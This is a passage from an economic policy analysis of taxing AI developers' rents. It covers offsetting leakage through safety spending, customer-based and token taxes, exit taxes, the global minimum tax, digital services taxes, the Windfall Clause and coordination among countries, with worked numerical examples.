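If *H* is the amount of development at home before the tax, *H* − *D* remains afterwards. To cancel out a safety-negative shift, public spending would have to reduce the risk of each remaining unit by

*D* × (*L* × *f* − *h*) ÷ (*H* − *D*)

In the pure rent tax example, risk rose by 0.3 units and 99.5 units of development remained at home, so spending would have to make the remaining home work 0.3% safer to offset the added risk. A poorly designed tax would require a much larger improvement. If home development fell from 100 to 90 units, 30% of the loss reappeared abroad and the foreign work was five times as risky, total risk would rise by 5 units. The remaining home work would then have to become 5.6% safer.

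Spending could also reduce risk abroad. If 40 units of work were already under way abroad, each with a risk of 5, published safety methods that lowered the risk to 4.8 per unit would remove 8 units of risk, more than the shift added. Foreign developers would have to adopt the methods, which is most likely if the methods are cheap or make the models more useful.

OpenAI lists several things public money could pay for, including a permanent CAISI with competitive salaries, classified computing facilities for testing, and grants to independent assessors. The money would matter especially under OpenAI's own proposal for mandatory testing. If CAISI failed to finish a test on time for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release its model without penalty, so a government that underfunded CAISI would in effect be waiving the test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concludes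 in its review of the proposal that most of what the system needs has yet to be built, including measurement methods and organisations able to carry out the assessments.

These institutions are cheap compared with the rents at stake. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became its AI Security Institute. In the earlier example, the 50% rent tax on the strong project would raise about seven times as much from a single model. Skilled testers and access to unreleased models may be harder to obtain than money. The tax would also raise revenue only once the models were profitable, and governments need the tests before then.

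A government could also pay for the tests from general taxation, so only spending that would not have happened without the tax helps offset a shift abroad. For example, voters might accept a larger testing budget if AI companies paid for it. No one has published an estimate of how much such spending would reduce risk, though a small reduction would be enough to offset the shift caused by a well-designed rent tax.

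## What one country can do alone to limit leakage

A government acting alone can choose a tax that a company would still owe after moving abroad, or it can make moving more expensive. A tax based on where customers are is more reliable, though it raises less money for a country that exports most of its AI.

### One company under four taxes

A hypothetical AI company has all its servers, researchers and managers in one country. It sells $40 billion of AI services a year to customers there and $60 billion to customers abroad, at the same profit margin. Its costs are $60 billion, including the normal return and $20 billion for research, so its rent is $40 billion. Residents of the country own three quarters of its shares. The government wants half of whatever rent it can tax. For simplicity, other countries don't tax the company, and moving is free and doesn't change its sales or costs.

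| What the tax depends on | Tax owed ($ billion) | Saved by moving servers | Saved by moving headquarters | Saved by moving research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the servers stand | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the company resides | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Where the owners live | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the customers are | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tax on owners misses the quarter of the rent that belongs to foreign shareholders. Domestic shareholders can avoid it only by leaving the country themselves or selling their shares to foreigners. The customer-based tax reaches only the 40% of the rent that comes from domestic sales, but the company can't avoid it without giving up its domestic customers.

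Moving its research saves a company no tax under any of these taxes. It can under an ordinary corporate income tax, because international rules assign much of the profit from an invention to the companies whose staff develop it and control the work. If a tax authority attributed half of the rent to the research team, moving that team would save $10 billion a year at a 50% rate. Moving a headquarters can also require moving people. The United States treats a company as American if it is incorporated there, but Britain also considers where its top managers make decisions.

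Governments have proposed or adopted taxes of all four kinds, though none is a pure rent tax. Representative Salinas's tax on data-centre electricity depends on where the servers are and, according to Leddy, would apply to sites with more than one megawatt of capacity. Senator Sanders's levy falls mainly on American companies. California's Proposition 40 would have fallen on resident owners, and Kenya's digital tax depends on where customers are.

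A US federal tax would be harder for owners to avoid than California's experience suggests, because American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live. A founder who moved from San Francisco to Dubai would escape a Californian tax but would still owe a federal one unless they also gave up American citizenship. Few other countries tax their citizens this way, so a British or French tax on owners would be easier to escape.

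The main drawback of the customer-based tax is that it reaches only the rent from domestic customers. Even at 100%, it would raise only $16 billion from this company, less than the $20 billion that the server-based tax raises at 50%. The other $24 billion of rent comes from customers abroad, whose governments could tax it. But the customer-based tax also applies to foreign developers. At 50%, a foreign developer with the same sales and costs would also owe $8 billion, even if it had no servers, staff or owners in the country. A tax on domestic servers or domestic companies would collect nothing from that developer.

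### The destination-based cash-flow tax

Economists' most fully developed customer-based rent tax is the destination-based cash-flow tax. It is a cash-flow tax with a border adjustment, which exempts revenue from exports and denies any deduction for imports. At rate *t*, a company owes

*t* × (sales to home customers − costs paid at home)

The border adjustment also blocks the usual ways of shifting profit. If a company pays its Irish subsidiary $20 billion a year for the right to use a model, an ordinary profit tax lets it deduct the fee. Under the destination-based tax, the fee counts as an import, so it doesn't reduce the company's tax.

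Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives proposed such a tax for the whole economy in 2016, at a rate of 20%. Retailers objected that they would lose the deduction for the foreign goods they sold. Supporters replied that the dollar would rise by 25% (1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25), making imports cheap enough to cancel out the loss. Nobody could promise that the dollar would rise that far or quickly enough, and the leaders dropped the plan in July 2017. No country has adopted the full tax, so the case for it rests on theory.

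A second difficulty is that the government would have to pay big exporters every year. The company in the example has home sales of $40 billion and home costs of $60 billion. At a rate of 50%, the government would pay it $10 billion a year, even though it earns a rent of $40 billion. In an economy-wide version, the stronger currency would offset this payment by reducing the value of the company's foreign sales in home currency, but voters would see only the government paying a very profitable AI company.

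A tax on AI alone would not move the currency, and without that adjustment it would no longer be a rent tax. A foreign developer with the same sales but all its costs abroad would have nothing to deduct. It would owe 50% of its $40 billion in sales, or $20 billion, while its domestic competitor received $10 billion. Faced with a 50% revenue tax, the foreign developer would probably leave the market or raise its prices steeply. The tax would also pay half the cost of any research a company moved into the country, which other governments would probably treat as an illegal subsidy.

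A government could avoid this problem by letting every developer deduct a share of its worldwide costs equal to the share of its sales made in the country. The domestic and foreign developers would then each have a taxable rent of $16 billion and owe $8 billion, as in the table. Many American states already divide a company's profit between states by sales alone.

This version needs reliable accounts from companies that may have no office in the country, and rules for locating customers. A bank with staff in 30 countries might buy a single licence through its London office, and a developer could sell through an independent foreign reseller to appear to have no domestic customers. Some models have no price of their own because they come free with a phone or a search engine. Consumption taxes face similar problems. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to modernise these taxes to handle cross-border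 digital sales without compliance costs that drive business elsewhere.

### Would a token tax favour foreign models?

In May 2026 the American investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers. It would exempt open-source models and models that people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. The commentator Dave Friedman objected that tokens measure economic value poorly and that their prices fall too quickly for a fixed charge. He also argued that taxing domestic providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because American customers would buy from them instead, as The AI Daily Brief reported. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, also said the tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive, according to Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*.

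Friedman and Luckey are right about a tax that only domestic providers pay. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5% to the price of a model that sells for $10, but it doubles the price of one that sells for 50 cents. The tax would therefore push customers away from American models most strongly in cheap, routine work, where Chinese models already compete well. American providers would also owe the tax on their exports, while their foreign competitors would not.

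A border adjustment would remove most of this disadvantage. The government would tax foreign providers' sales to home customers and exempt domestic providers' exports. Under a 5% revenue tax without a border adjustment, the company in the example would owe $5 billion, including $3 billion on foreign sales. With the adjustment, it would owe $2 billion, and foreign providers would pay the same rate on their sales in the country. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax of this general kind, which sellers would add to the price at the point of sale.

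Value-added tax is the best evidence that a country can practically tax foreign companies' AI sales to its own customers. Since 2003 the European Union has required sellers outside it to charge the tax on digital services for European consumers, and more than 100 countries now have similar rules. Businesses that buy foreign services usually report the tax themselves. Collection should be easier for AI because a few large companies make most of the sales. Europe's new carbon border charge is a less useful precedent because it applies to goods that pass through customs. If a tax targets only digital companies, the United States may threaten tariffs in response.

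A border adjustment can't tax a model that is free to download. When Airbnb downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and runs it on American servers, there is no import to tax. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would make them even cheaper relative to American closed models. A government could instead tax the cloud company that runs the model, but that would miss businesses that use their own servers. A rent tax largely avoids the problem because in theory it doesn't raise the price of the taxed companies' models.

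The token tax in Representative Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on 6 August, would do less damage to cheap models than Cuban's would, because a percentage charge can't double their price. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, companies would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens they process or 3% of the value of their AI transactions, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Foreign providers would still gain an advantage if the bill's definition of a taxable company left them out.

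### A simulation of moving the servers

Wossnig tested Luckey's objection in a simulated economy resembling Britain's. The country gets its AI from a foreign company and sends rent worth about 13% of national output abroad each year through licence fees. The government imposes a 10% levy on the value of AI used in the country, which includes both what AI adds to production and the rent. The levy raises about 3.7% of national output, and it raised about the same amount when Wossnig reduced the share of the AI computing located in the country from 100% to 20%.

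This result follows from how Wossnig defined the tax base, as the paper acknowledges. The levy is 10% of the value of AI used in the country, wherever the servers are, so moving them can't change the revenue unless it also changes how much AI people use. The simulation illustrates the difference between a server-based and a customer-based tax, but it is not evidence of how developers would behave.

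In a separate test, Wossnig assumed that developers supply less AI capability when a tax reduces the rent they keep. As the levy rose from zero to 40%, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level. Revenue was 5% to 25% lower than if developers had not cut supply, but it kept rising with the tax rate. A levy that took 3.7% of the reduced output would collect the equivalent of 2.9% of untaxed output.

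The 78% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Wossnig took the strength of the response from research on investment in general and capped the loss in each period to keep the long-run effect believable. Developers would not respond this way to a perfect rent tax if they could fund every worthwhile project. But Wossnig's levy also falls on value that isn't rent, so some loss of output is plausible.

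In another test, the foreign company could record part of its rent in a low-tax country. With several taxes in force together, making the rent easier to shift reduced the government's revenue from about 7.6% to 5.3% of output. So even if a company can't escape a levy by moving its servers, it may still owe less by shifting rent in its accounts. To prevent this, the tax has to depend on who uses the AI, regardless of which subsidiary the contract names as the seller.

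Wossnig concludes that Luckey's objection is decisive for the United States, where the providers are based, but not for a country that imports its AI. But the objection depends more on the design of the tax, and less on the country imposing it, than Wossnig suggests. The United States could also tax AI sold to American customers, whether the provider is American or foreign, and exempt exports. Exempting exports would lose the United States more revenue than it would lose Britain, because American companies earn so much abroad, but the tax would not give American customers a reason to buy foreign models.

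### Exit taxes

An exit tax treats a person or company that leaves as if it had sold its assets on the day of departure. Suppose the company in the example owns models that will earn rents with a present value of $60 billion. A 50% tax based on company residence would collect $30 billion of that over time if the company stayed. A 50% exit tax would collect the same amount when the company left, so moving would not reduce its tax on those models.

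The exit tax does much less to keep development of the next model in the country, because a model that doesn't exist yet has no clear value to tax. Founders can also leave while their company is still worth little, as the founders of Manus did. An exit tax is therefore better at protecting revenue from past success than at preventing leakage.

Even existing assets are hard to value. When Facebook transferred rights to its technology to an Irish subsidiary in 2010, it valued them at about $6 billion, while the American tax authority argued for more than twice as much. In 2025 a court chose a figure much closer to Facebook's. An AI model could become obsolete before such a case reached court. The government can reduce the problem by taxing the income the assets later earn, but it then has to collect from a company that may have few ties to the country.

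Many governments have exit taxes. Since 2008 the United States has taxed the unrealised gains of wealthy people who give up their citizenship. European Union members tax companies that move assets or their tax residence abroad, and generally let them pay over five years if they stay within Europe. Norway tightened its exit tax after it raised its wealth tax in 2022 and dozens of rich Norwegians moved to Switzerland that year.

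There is little good evidence on how many departures exit taxes prevent, partly because people who stay may never have planned to leave. Announcing an exit tax in advance can speed up departures, since people who leave before it takes effect don't pay it. A founder may also owe tax on shares that are hard to sell and later lose their value, which gives people another reason to start their companies elsewhere.

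### Rules against moving headquarters on paper

American tax rules still treat a company that moves its headquarters abroad through a merger as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the combined company, but some companies have avoided this by staying below the limit. In 2015 the medical-device maker Medtronic merged with a smaller company based in Ireland and became legally Irish, while its managers stayed in Minnesota. Its former shareholders owned about 70% of the combined company. In 2016 new Treasury rules led the drug company Pfizer to abandon a similar merger worth $160 billion. Such deals became rare after Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, so the stricter rules don't fully explain the decline.

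Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would go further for AI companies. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would count as American if the American company's former shareholders held more than 50% of it. It would also count as American if its managers ran it mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. To stop counting as American, a developer worth $800 billion would have to merge with a foreign company worth at least as much, compared with about $200 billion under the present limit. It would probably have to move its senior managers abroad too. The bill would also force AI companies to separate from their other businesses, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

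These rules mainly protect revenue, because moving a headquarters only on paper moves no research abroad. They can even encourage leakage, because both the present law and Sanders's bill exempt a company with substantial business in its new country. Under current regulations, that means having at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets and income there. An AI company determined to escape the tax would therefore have a reason to move a quarter of its researchers and computers as well as its legal address.

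### Research allowances

A government can also pay companies to keep research at home. From 2022 American companies had to deduct research spending over five years if they did the work in the United States, and over 15 years if they did it abroad. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research but kept the 15-year rule for foreign research. At a 21% tax rate, $100 of research in the United States then costs a profitable company $79 after tax. The same research abroad costs about $89 if the company deducts it in equal yearly amounts and discounts future savings at 10% a year.

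That is a large difference. In Wilson's study, companies moved research between American states in response to smaller differences, though moving it abroad is harder. The 2025 change is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on AI developers, and an immediate deduction is worth less to a company with no taxable profit.

Research allowances can't offset a badly designed rent tax. A 10% credit on the example company's $20 billion research budget is worth $2 billion a year, while moving its headquarters abroad would save it $20 billion under the residence-based tax. Higher rent increases the tax but not the credit, which depends only on research spending. The company might also move its headquarters, leave its researchers where they were, and still claim the credit. The country would lose tax revenue, but this would not be leakage because the research would stay.

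The combination works better with a customer-based tax. The company then saves no tax by leaving, so even the $2 billion credit gives it a financial reason to keep its research in the country. The government could pay for the credit out of the $8 billion the tax collects and have $6 billion left. Other countries could offer larger credits, but they could do that even if this country had no AI tax.

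### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. He said he wanted to stop the centres going abroad "because China will take all of them", and that his administration would block a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said that the most advanced AI must remain in American hands (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*).

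Trump made the threat without giving a tax rate, a start date or a definition of the companies that would pay, and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) notes that Trump also didn't explain whether he would ask Congress, which has the constitutional power to impose federal taxes, or try to use powers he already had.

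A tax on foreign servers could make sense alongside a domestic tax that depends on where servers are located. The company in the example would save $20 billion a year by moving its servers abroad, and an equal tax on those servers would cancel the saving. But the United States has no such rent tax, and companies build abroad for other reasons, such as speed, data laws and protection against failures at a single site. Taxing foreign servers would make these companies' services more expensive without correcting any tax advantage.

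The tax could also help foreign competitors. An American company that needed servers in Finland for European customers would pay it, while a French or Chinese company using a similar site would not. If the American company withdrew, those customers would have to buy elsewhere. Trump's remark about China could mean either that China would seize the data centres or that it would win the business. If he meant the second, the tax might cause the result he wants to prevent.

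Much would depend on whether renting a data centre counts as building one. A tax on owners of data centres might miss OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building, and companies could respond by renting from foreign owners. A tax on users would be harder to avoid, but it would also apply to ordinary cloud services around the world. Either tax would give new AI companies another reason to incorporate outside the United States.

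The threat may affect investment even before it becomes law. The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) warned that the proposal could disrupt American developers' expansion. But by early December 2026, neither the White House nor Congress appeared to have published the text of the proposal. Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, so a tax would probably need their votes. Trump could act sooner by tightening the rules on chip exports.

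## Whether countries could tax AI rents together

If every country that could host a frontier developer taxed rent at the same rate, no developer could save tax by moving. Developers would then choose locations based on researchers, electricity and other business considerations, as they would without the tax. But each government would have a reason to set a slightly lower rate than the others and collect tax from the companies that moved in.

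### Why countries undercut each other

Suppose two countries each host AI companies that earn $100 billion a year in rents. The companies could earn the same rents in either country, and moving would cost them the equivalent of $5 billion a year. Each government cares only about revenue and chooses between taxing rents at 50% and at 40%.

| Yearly revenue in $ billion | B charges 50% | B charges 40% |
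|---|---|---|
| A charges 50% | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| A charges 40% | A 80, B 0 | A 40, B 40 |

If A charges 50% and B charges 40%, A's companies keep $50 billion by staying and $55 billion by moving, so they all move. B then collects $80 billion, which is 40% of the two countries' combined $200 billion. Whichever of the two rates B charges, A raises more by charging 40%, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries charge 40%, and each collects $10 billion less than if both had charged 50%.

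The two countries could keep undercutting each other below 40%, until their rates reached about 10%. Further undercutting would then bring in no extra revenue, because a country would have to charge less than 5% to attract the other's companies, and 5% of $200 billion is no more than it already collects. If the two governments cut their rates in step, they would lose four fifths of their revenue even though no company moved.

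The dilemma is much weaker when companies would lose rent by moving. If companies could earn only 80 abroad for every 100 they earn at home, B would have to cut its rate to about 31% to attract them from a country charging 50%. It would then collect about $56 billion, only slightly more than the $50 billion it collected before. If they could earn only 60, B would have to cut its rate to about 8% and would collect $13 billion, so it would undercut only if it valued the extra jobs and expertise at more than $37 billion a year.

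### What could hold an agreement together

Governments deal with each other year after year, so B has to consider how A will respond. Suppose B undercuts A for one year and collects $80 billion, after which A also charges 40% and each collects $40 billion a year. If B values a dollar of next year's revenue at δ dollars today, it does better to keep the agreement when

50 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 40δ ÷ (1 − δ)

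This simplifies to δ ≥ 0.75, so B would have to value next year's dollar at 75 cents or more, which a reasonably patient government would do. But if B could hide its tax breaks for three years before A responded, the threshold would rise to about 91 cents. The calculation also assumes that half of the rent returns to A once the rates are equal. Companies that had formed a cluster in B might stay there, and A's threat to match B's rate would then deter B much less.

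If A charged 50%, a penalty of more than $30 billion a year would leave B with nothing to gain from undercutting it. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion to make 50% the better choice for B even if A had already cut its own rate. Someone would also have to impose the penalty, and a tariff, the usual choice, raises prices in the country that imposes it.

A top-up tax avoids that cost. Suppose A can collect the difference whenever B taxes companies at less than 50%. Every company then pays 50% wherever it works, so none gains by moving to B. If B charges its own companies 40%, it collects $40 billion and A collects the other $10 billion. B would do better to charge 50% and keep all $50 billion. But A needs some legal power over companies in B, which it may have if they have a parent company, a subsidiary or customers in A.

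### How the global minimum tax works

The global minimum tax uses this mechanism with a rate of 15%. It covers multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, and the calculation has four steps for each country where a group operates:

1. Divide the group's tax in that country by its profit there to get its effective tax rate.
2. If this rate is below 15%, subtract it from 15% to get the top-up rate.
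3. Subtract an allowance for staff and tangible assets from the profit. The allowance is shrinking and will settle at 5% of payroll plus 5% of the assets' value.
4. Multiply what is left of the profit by the top-up rate.

Suppose a group earns $10 billion in a country and owes $0.5 billion of tax there, an effective rate of 5%. The top-up rate is 10%. If the group has a payroll of $1 billion and tangible assets of $5 billion there, the long-run allowance is $0.3 billion, and the top-up tax is 10% of $9.7 billion, or $0.97 billion.

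The country where the group earned the profit can collect this money first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the money among themselves. RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises* sets out this order. If a country leaves the profit untaxed, the company therefore still pays, but to another government.

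No country has to adopt the rules, but those that do must apply them consistently, and all members of the agreement accept that others may apply them. More than 65 countries had begun to implement the tax by January 2026, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). By May, 50 jurisdictions had completed the OECD's recognition process for their domestic top-up taxes and 44 for their rules on parent companies, RegFollower reported. The 50 include Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, whose taxes qualified from the start of 2025, and Japan, whose tax qualified from April 2026, according to EY (2025). Several places where an AI company might look for a lower rate therefore already charge 15%.

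Low-tax countries seem to have responded as the theory predicts. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Speck (2026) notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. These revenue forecasts don't show whether any real work moved. Ireland's ordinary rate was already 12.5%, so the increase there was small.

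### The arrangement for American companies

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups to American companies. He later dropped the threat, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. In June 2025 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from part of the system. A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* reports that some EU members were still objecting in December. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiate these rules through the OECD approved the exemption, known as the side-by-side arrangement.

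The exemption removes the second and third chances to collect the tax, because foreign governments can no longer top up an American group's tax on profits it earns outside their territory. Each can still apply a domestic top-up tax to profits the group earns within its territory. In the example, an American developer would still owe the $0.97 billion if it had earned the profit in the Emirates. If it had earned the profit in a country without a domestic top-up tax, only the United States could collect more. American law taxes such profits at up to about 14%, including credit for foreign tax. But it averages them across countries, so high taxes in Germany can offset low taxes in a tax haven.

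To qualify for the exemption, a country must tax corporate profits at a headline rate of at least 20%, have a minimum tax of at least 15%, and tax its companies' foreign profits broadly. It must also show no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). Only the United States had qualified when *Side by Side UPE Safe Harbour* described the system. The low federal tax rates that Ramzanali reported for Amazon and Microsoft do not necessarily mean that the United States fails the last condition, because the test considers companies as a whole and over time, and the minimum tax rules generally count tax that quick deductions only postpone.

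The arrangement gives American developers a small reason to stay, because a group that moved its parent company abroad would lose the exemption. The participating countries plan to finish a review by 2029. They will look for companies that have moved their headquarters in this way and for profits building up in low-tax countries without domestic top-up taxes. They have committed to act if they find substantial problems, but they haven't agreed how.

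### What a 15% floor can do for a higher rent tax

In the earlier example, the company could earn a rent of 80 abroad instead of 100 at home. A 15% floor would raise the highest home tax rate at which it would stay from 25% to 37%. Keeping it at home under a 50% rent tax would require a floor of about 31%, or 45% if it could earn the full 100 abroad.

The present floor also allows other tax breaks. Since 2026 a group can count certain incentives for spending or production as though they were tax it had paid. The usual limit is 5.5% of its payroll or of the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets in the country, whichever is greater. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of computers and writes them off evenly over five years, at $2 billion a year. The host country can then give it $110 million a year in such tax breaks without triggering a top-up. If the site earns a rent of $1.8 billion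 a year, these breaks equal about six percentage points of tax on it.

Governments can also compete by offering cheap land, cheap electricity or faster permits, which matter more than tax to many data centres. Speck asks whether the minimum tax will lead to another round of competition through incentives and regulation. For AI, competition through weak regulation would be more worrying than competition through incentives.

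The global minimum tax helps limit profit shifting but does little to influence where the next frontier developer starts. A large company that sells its model's rights to a subsidiary in Singapore can no longer expect to pay almost no tax there. But a start-up with revenue below €750 million can still base itself in a low-tax country, and a developer with no profit owes no top-up tax anywhere.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

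A digital services tax usually takes a few percent of a large technology company's revenue from users in a country, whether or not the company makes a profit. Governments adopted these taxes because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. According to Human Rights Watch, for example, Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. A customer-based AI tax would probably cause the same dispute as digital services taxes, because American companies would pay most of it.

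In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, even if it had a trade deal with the United States. More than a dozen countries already had such taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The US Supreme Court had struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, and the power he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But Section 301 of the Trade Act allows longer-lasting tariffs if an investigation finds that a foreign practice unfairly burdens American trade. The United States used it against France's digital services tax in 2019, and in November 2026 the US Trade Representative reached such findings against 14 economies over manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

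These threats can work. Canada abandoned its 3% tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Suppose a country expects to collect $1 billion a year from American AI companies and exports $50 billion of goods a year to the United States. A 10% tariff on those goods would cost $5 billion a year if export volumes didn't change. American buyers would bear part of that, but the exporting country could easily lose more than the tax would raise.

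Taxing rent instead of revenue might not prevent US retaliation, because the companies with the highest rents are also likely to be American. Adopting the tax jointly would protect countries better. A US tariff on one country's exports raises relatively few prices for Americans, but if 40 countries adopted the same AI tax, retaliating against all of them would raise prices on a large share of US imports. Countries that buy most of their AI from abroad have few developers to lose, so protection from retaliation may be a better reason for them to coordinate than fear that developers will leave.

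Two sets of international talks could lead to such an agreement. In late October 2026, the countries that work through the OECD asked it to plan how to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Dozens of governments are also negotiating a UN tax treaty that they could adopt in 2027. Human Rights Watch reports that African countries have proposed letting governments tax companies where payments and market activity take place. The United States has walked out of the UN talks, so a treaty might protect its members from legal disputes with each other but not from American tariffs.

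### A higher floor for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes building on the OECD agreement instead of creating a separate AI tax. Governments would gradually raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals, perhaps to 25%. Each country would still set its own rates for other companies. With a 25% minimum, the staying condition would allow a home rate of up to 45% if the company could earn 80 abroad, or up to 30% if it could earn the full 100 there.

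The second part of the proposal would give more taxing rights to the countries where customers live. It uses the other half of the OECD's 2021 plan, which has stalled mainly because of American objections. That half would let those countries tax a quarter of a company's profit above a 10% margin. If a company had revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion, its profit above the margin would be $30 billion. Customers' countries could tax $7.5 billion of that, and a country with 10% of the sales could tax $0.75 billion. The Windfall Trust would raise the share from a quarter to as much as half, which could double these amounts.

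The Windfall Trust presents the higher minimum as a way to capture rents, but the size of a company's profit is a poor measure of rent. A company that earned a normal return of 10% on $1 trillion invested would make $100 billion a year and no rent. It might still face the top rate, because the minimum tax exempts only a small return on payroll and tangible assets. A larger exemption that reflected risk would bring the proposal closer to a rent tax. The Windfall Trust also acknowledges that companies might split into smaller ones to stay in a lower bracket.

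It estimates that a 25% minimum tax could raise at least $400 billion a year, compared with an OECD estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion for the 15% minimum. But it calls its figure a ballpark estimate and seems to apply the higher rate to multinationals in general. A tax on only a few AI companies would raise much less. Any estimate also depends on whether the United States takes part, since other countries can no longer top up the tax on profits that American groups earn there.

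The Windfall Trust expects tax experts to be deeply sceptical of its plan. It replies that the proposal is for the long term, that American policy may change after an election, and that crises can make governments accept ideas they previously rejected. International cooperation attracts some interest in the United States. Clausing, in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, proposes aligning American corporate taxes more closely with international collective action.

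The time needed to set up a joint tax may be the larger obstacle. Governments agreed on the minimum tax in 2021, the first countries applied it in 2024, and negotiators were still settling the American exemption in 2026. Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor in Geneva, told Transformer that a global AI tax could take about as long and that governments should study one now. Spencer Bastani does not expect countries to coordinate as such a tax would require in the present political climate.

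### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to share their rents without waiting for governments. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding pledge by AI companies to donate much of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier suggested a version for profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year.

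A company that signed the pledge would owe the money wherever it moved, so the pledge would not give it a reason to leave a country. But investors could avoid the pledge by backing a competitor that had not signed. Like an expected rent tax, the pledge would reduce how much money a developer could raise by selling a given share of the company. If only the most responsible developers signed, the pledge would put them at a disadvantage.

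O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that companies could pay in shares instead of cash, or give new investors a claim on profits that ranked ahead of the pledge. A former equity analyst objected that neither change would help much. A company can sell $1 billion of shares to fund a cash payment, or pay in shares and then spend $1 billion buying shares back, so the form of payment hardly matters. Ranking ahead of the pledge matters mainly in a bankruptcy, when a company would owe nothing under the pledge anyway.

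Exempting new shares would protect new investors but weaken the pledge. If a company with 80 shares promised half of its windfall and then issued 10 exempt shares, the pledge would fall from 50% to 44% of the windfall. A start-up that raised money many times could shrink the pledge to almost nothing. O'Keefe later favoured issuing special low-ranking shares when a company signs and holding them in trust. New investors could then see the claim and pay less for their own shares, but the company would have to give up more ownership to raise the same amount.

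OpenAI's history supports the objection. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit that controlled it. It removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring, which SoftBank had made a condition of part of a large investment. A pledge that took effect only if all the main competitors signed would remove the disadvantage. Competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to this, though a government could permit or require it.

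### How few countries would be enough

An agreement to prevent relocation needs to include only the countries a developer might plausibly move to. Suppose a company earns a rent of 100 at home, pays a 50% rent tax and faces the same moving cost of 5. It would move to a country charging 15% only if it could earn a rent of more than about 65 there before tax. Many countries have too few researchers, too little spare electricity or too little access to chips to make that possible. Leaving them out would weaken the agreement little, at least until they built up these resources.

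| Countries with the same rent tax | Where an American developer might still go |
|---|---|
| United States alone | Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the Gulf |
| Those countries except the Gulf states | The Gulf, Singapore, Switzerland or India |
| The same group plus the Gulf states and Singapore | Switzerland, India and a few smaller locations |
| The same group plus China | Much the same places |

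These are judgements about where developers could work, not estimates of where they would go. They suggest that perhaps ten governments acting together, counting the European Union as one, could remove most of the tax advantage of moving. The group would still have to stop its members from undercutting each other.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the club. In his simulations, no ambitious coalition survived without a penalty for non-members, because each country did better by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts. A tariff of a few percent could hold together a large coalition with a moderate carbon price, but much higher carbon prices required stronger penalties. A club of countries taxing AI rents would probably also need stronger penalties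 to sustain higher taxes, since a country gains more by undercutting a 50% tax than a 20% one.

An AI club could tax sales to its own customers instead of imposing tariffs on unrelated goods. Suppose a developer leaves a member country for an untaxed one, and each remaining member takes 50% of the rent from sales to its customers. If members accounted for 70% of the developer's sales, it would pay 35% of its total rent. If it could earn only 80 abroad instead of 100, it would keep 47 after moving, compared with 50 at home, so it would stay. Members would need to account for at least 63% of its sales to keep it from leaving, or 90% if it could earn the full 100 abroad. The United States, Europe and their allies could plausibly reach 63% for an American developer, but 90% would be much harder.

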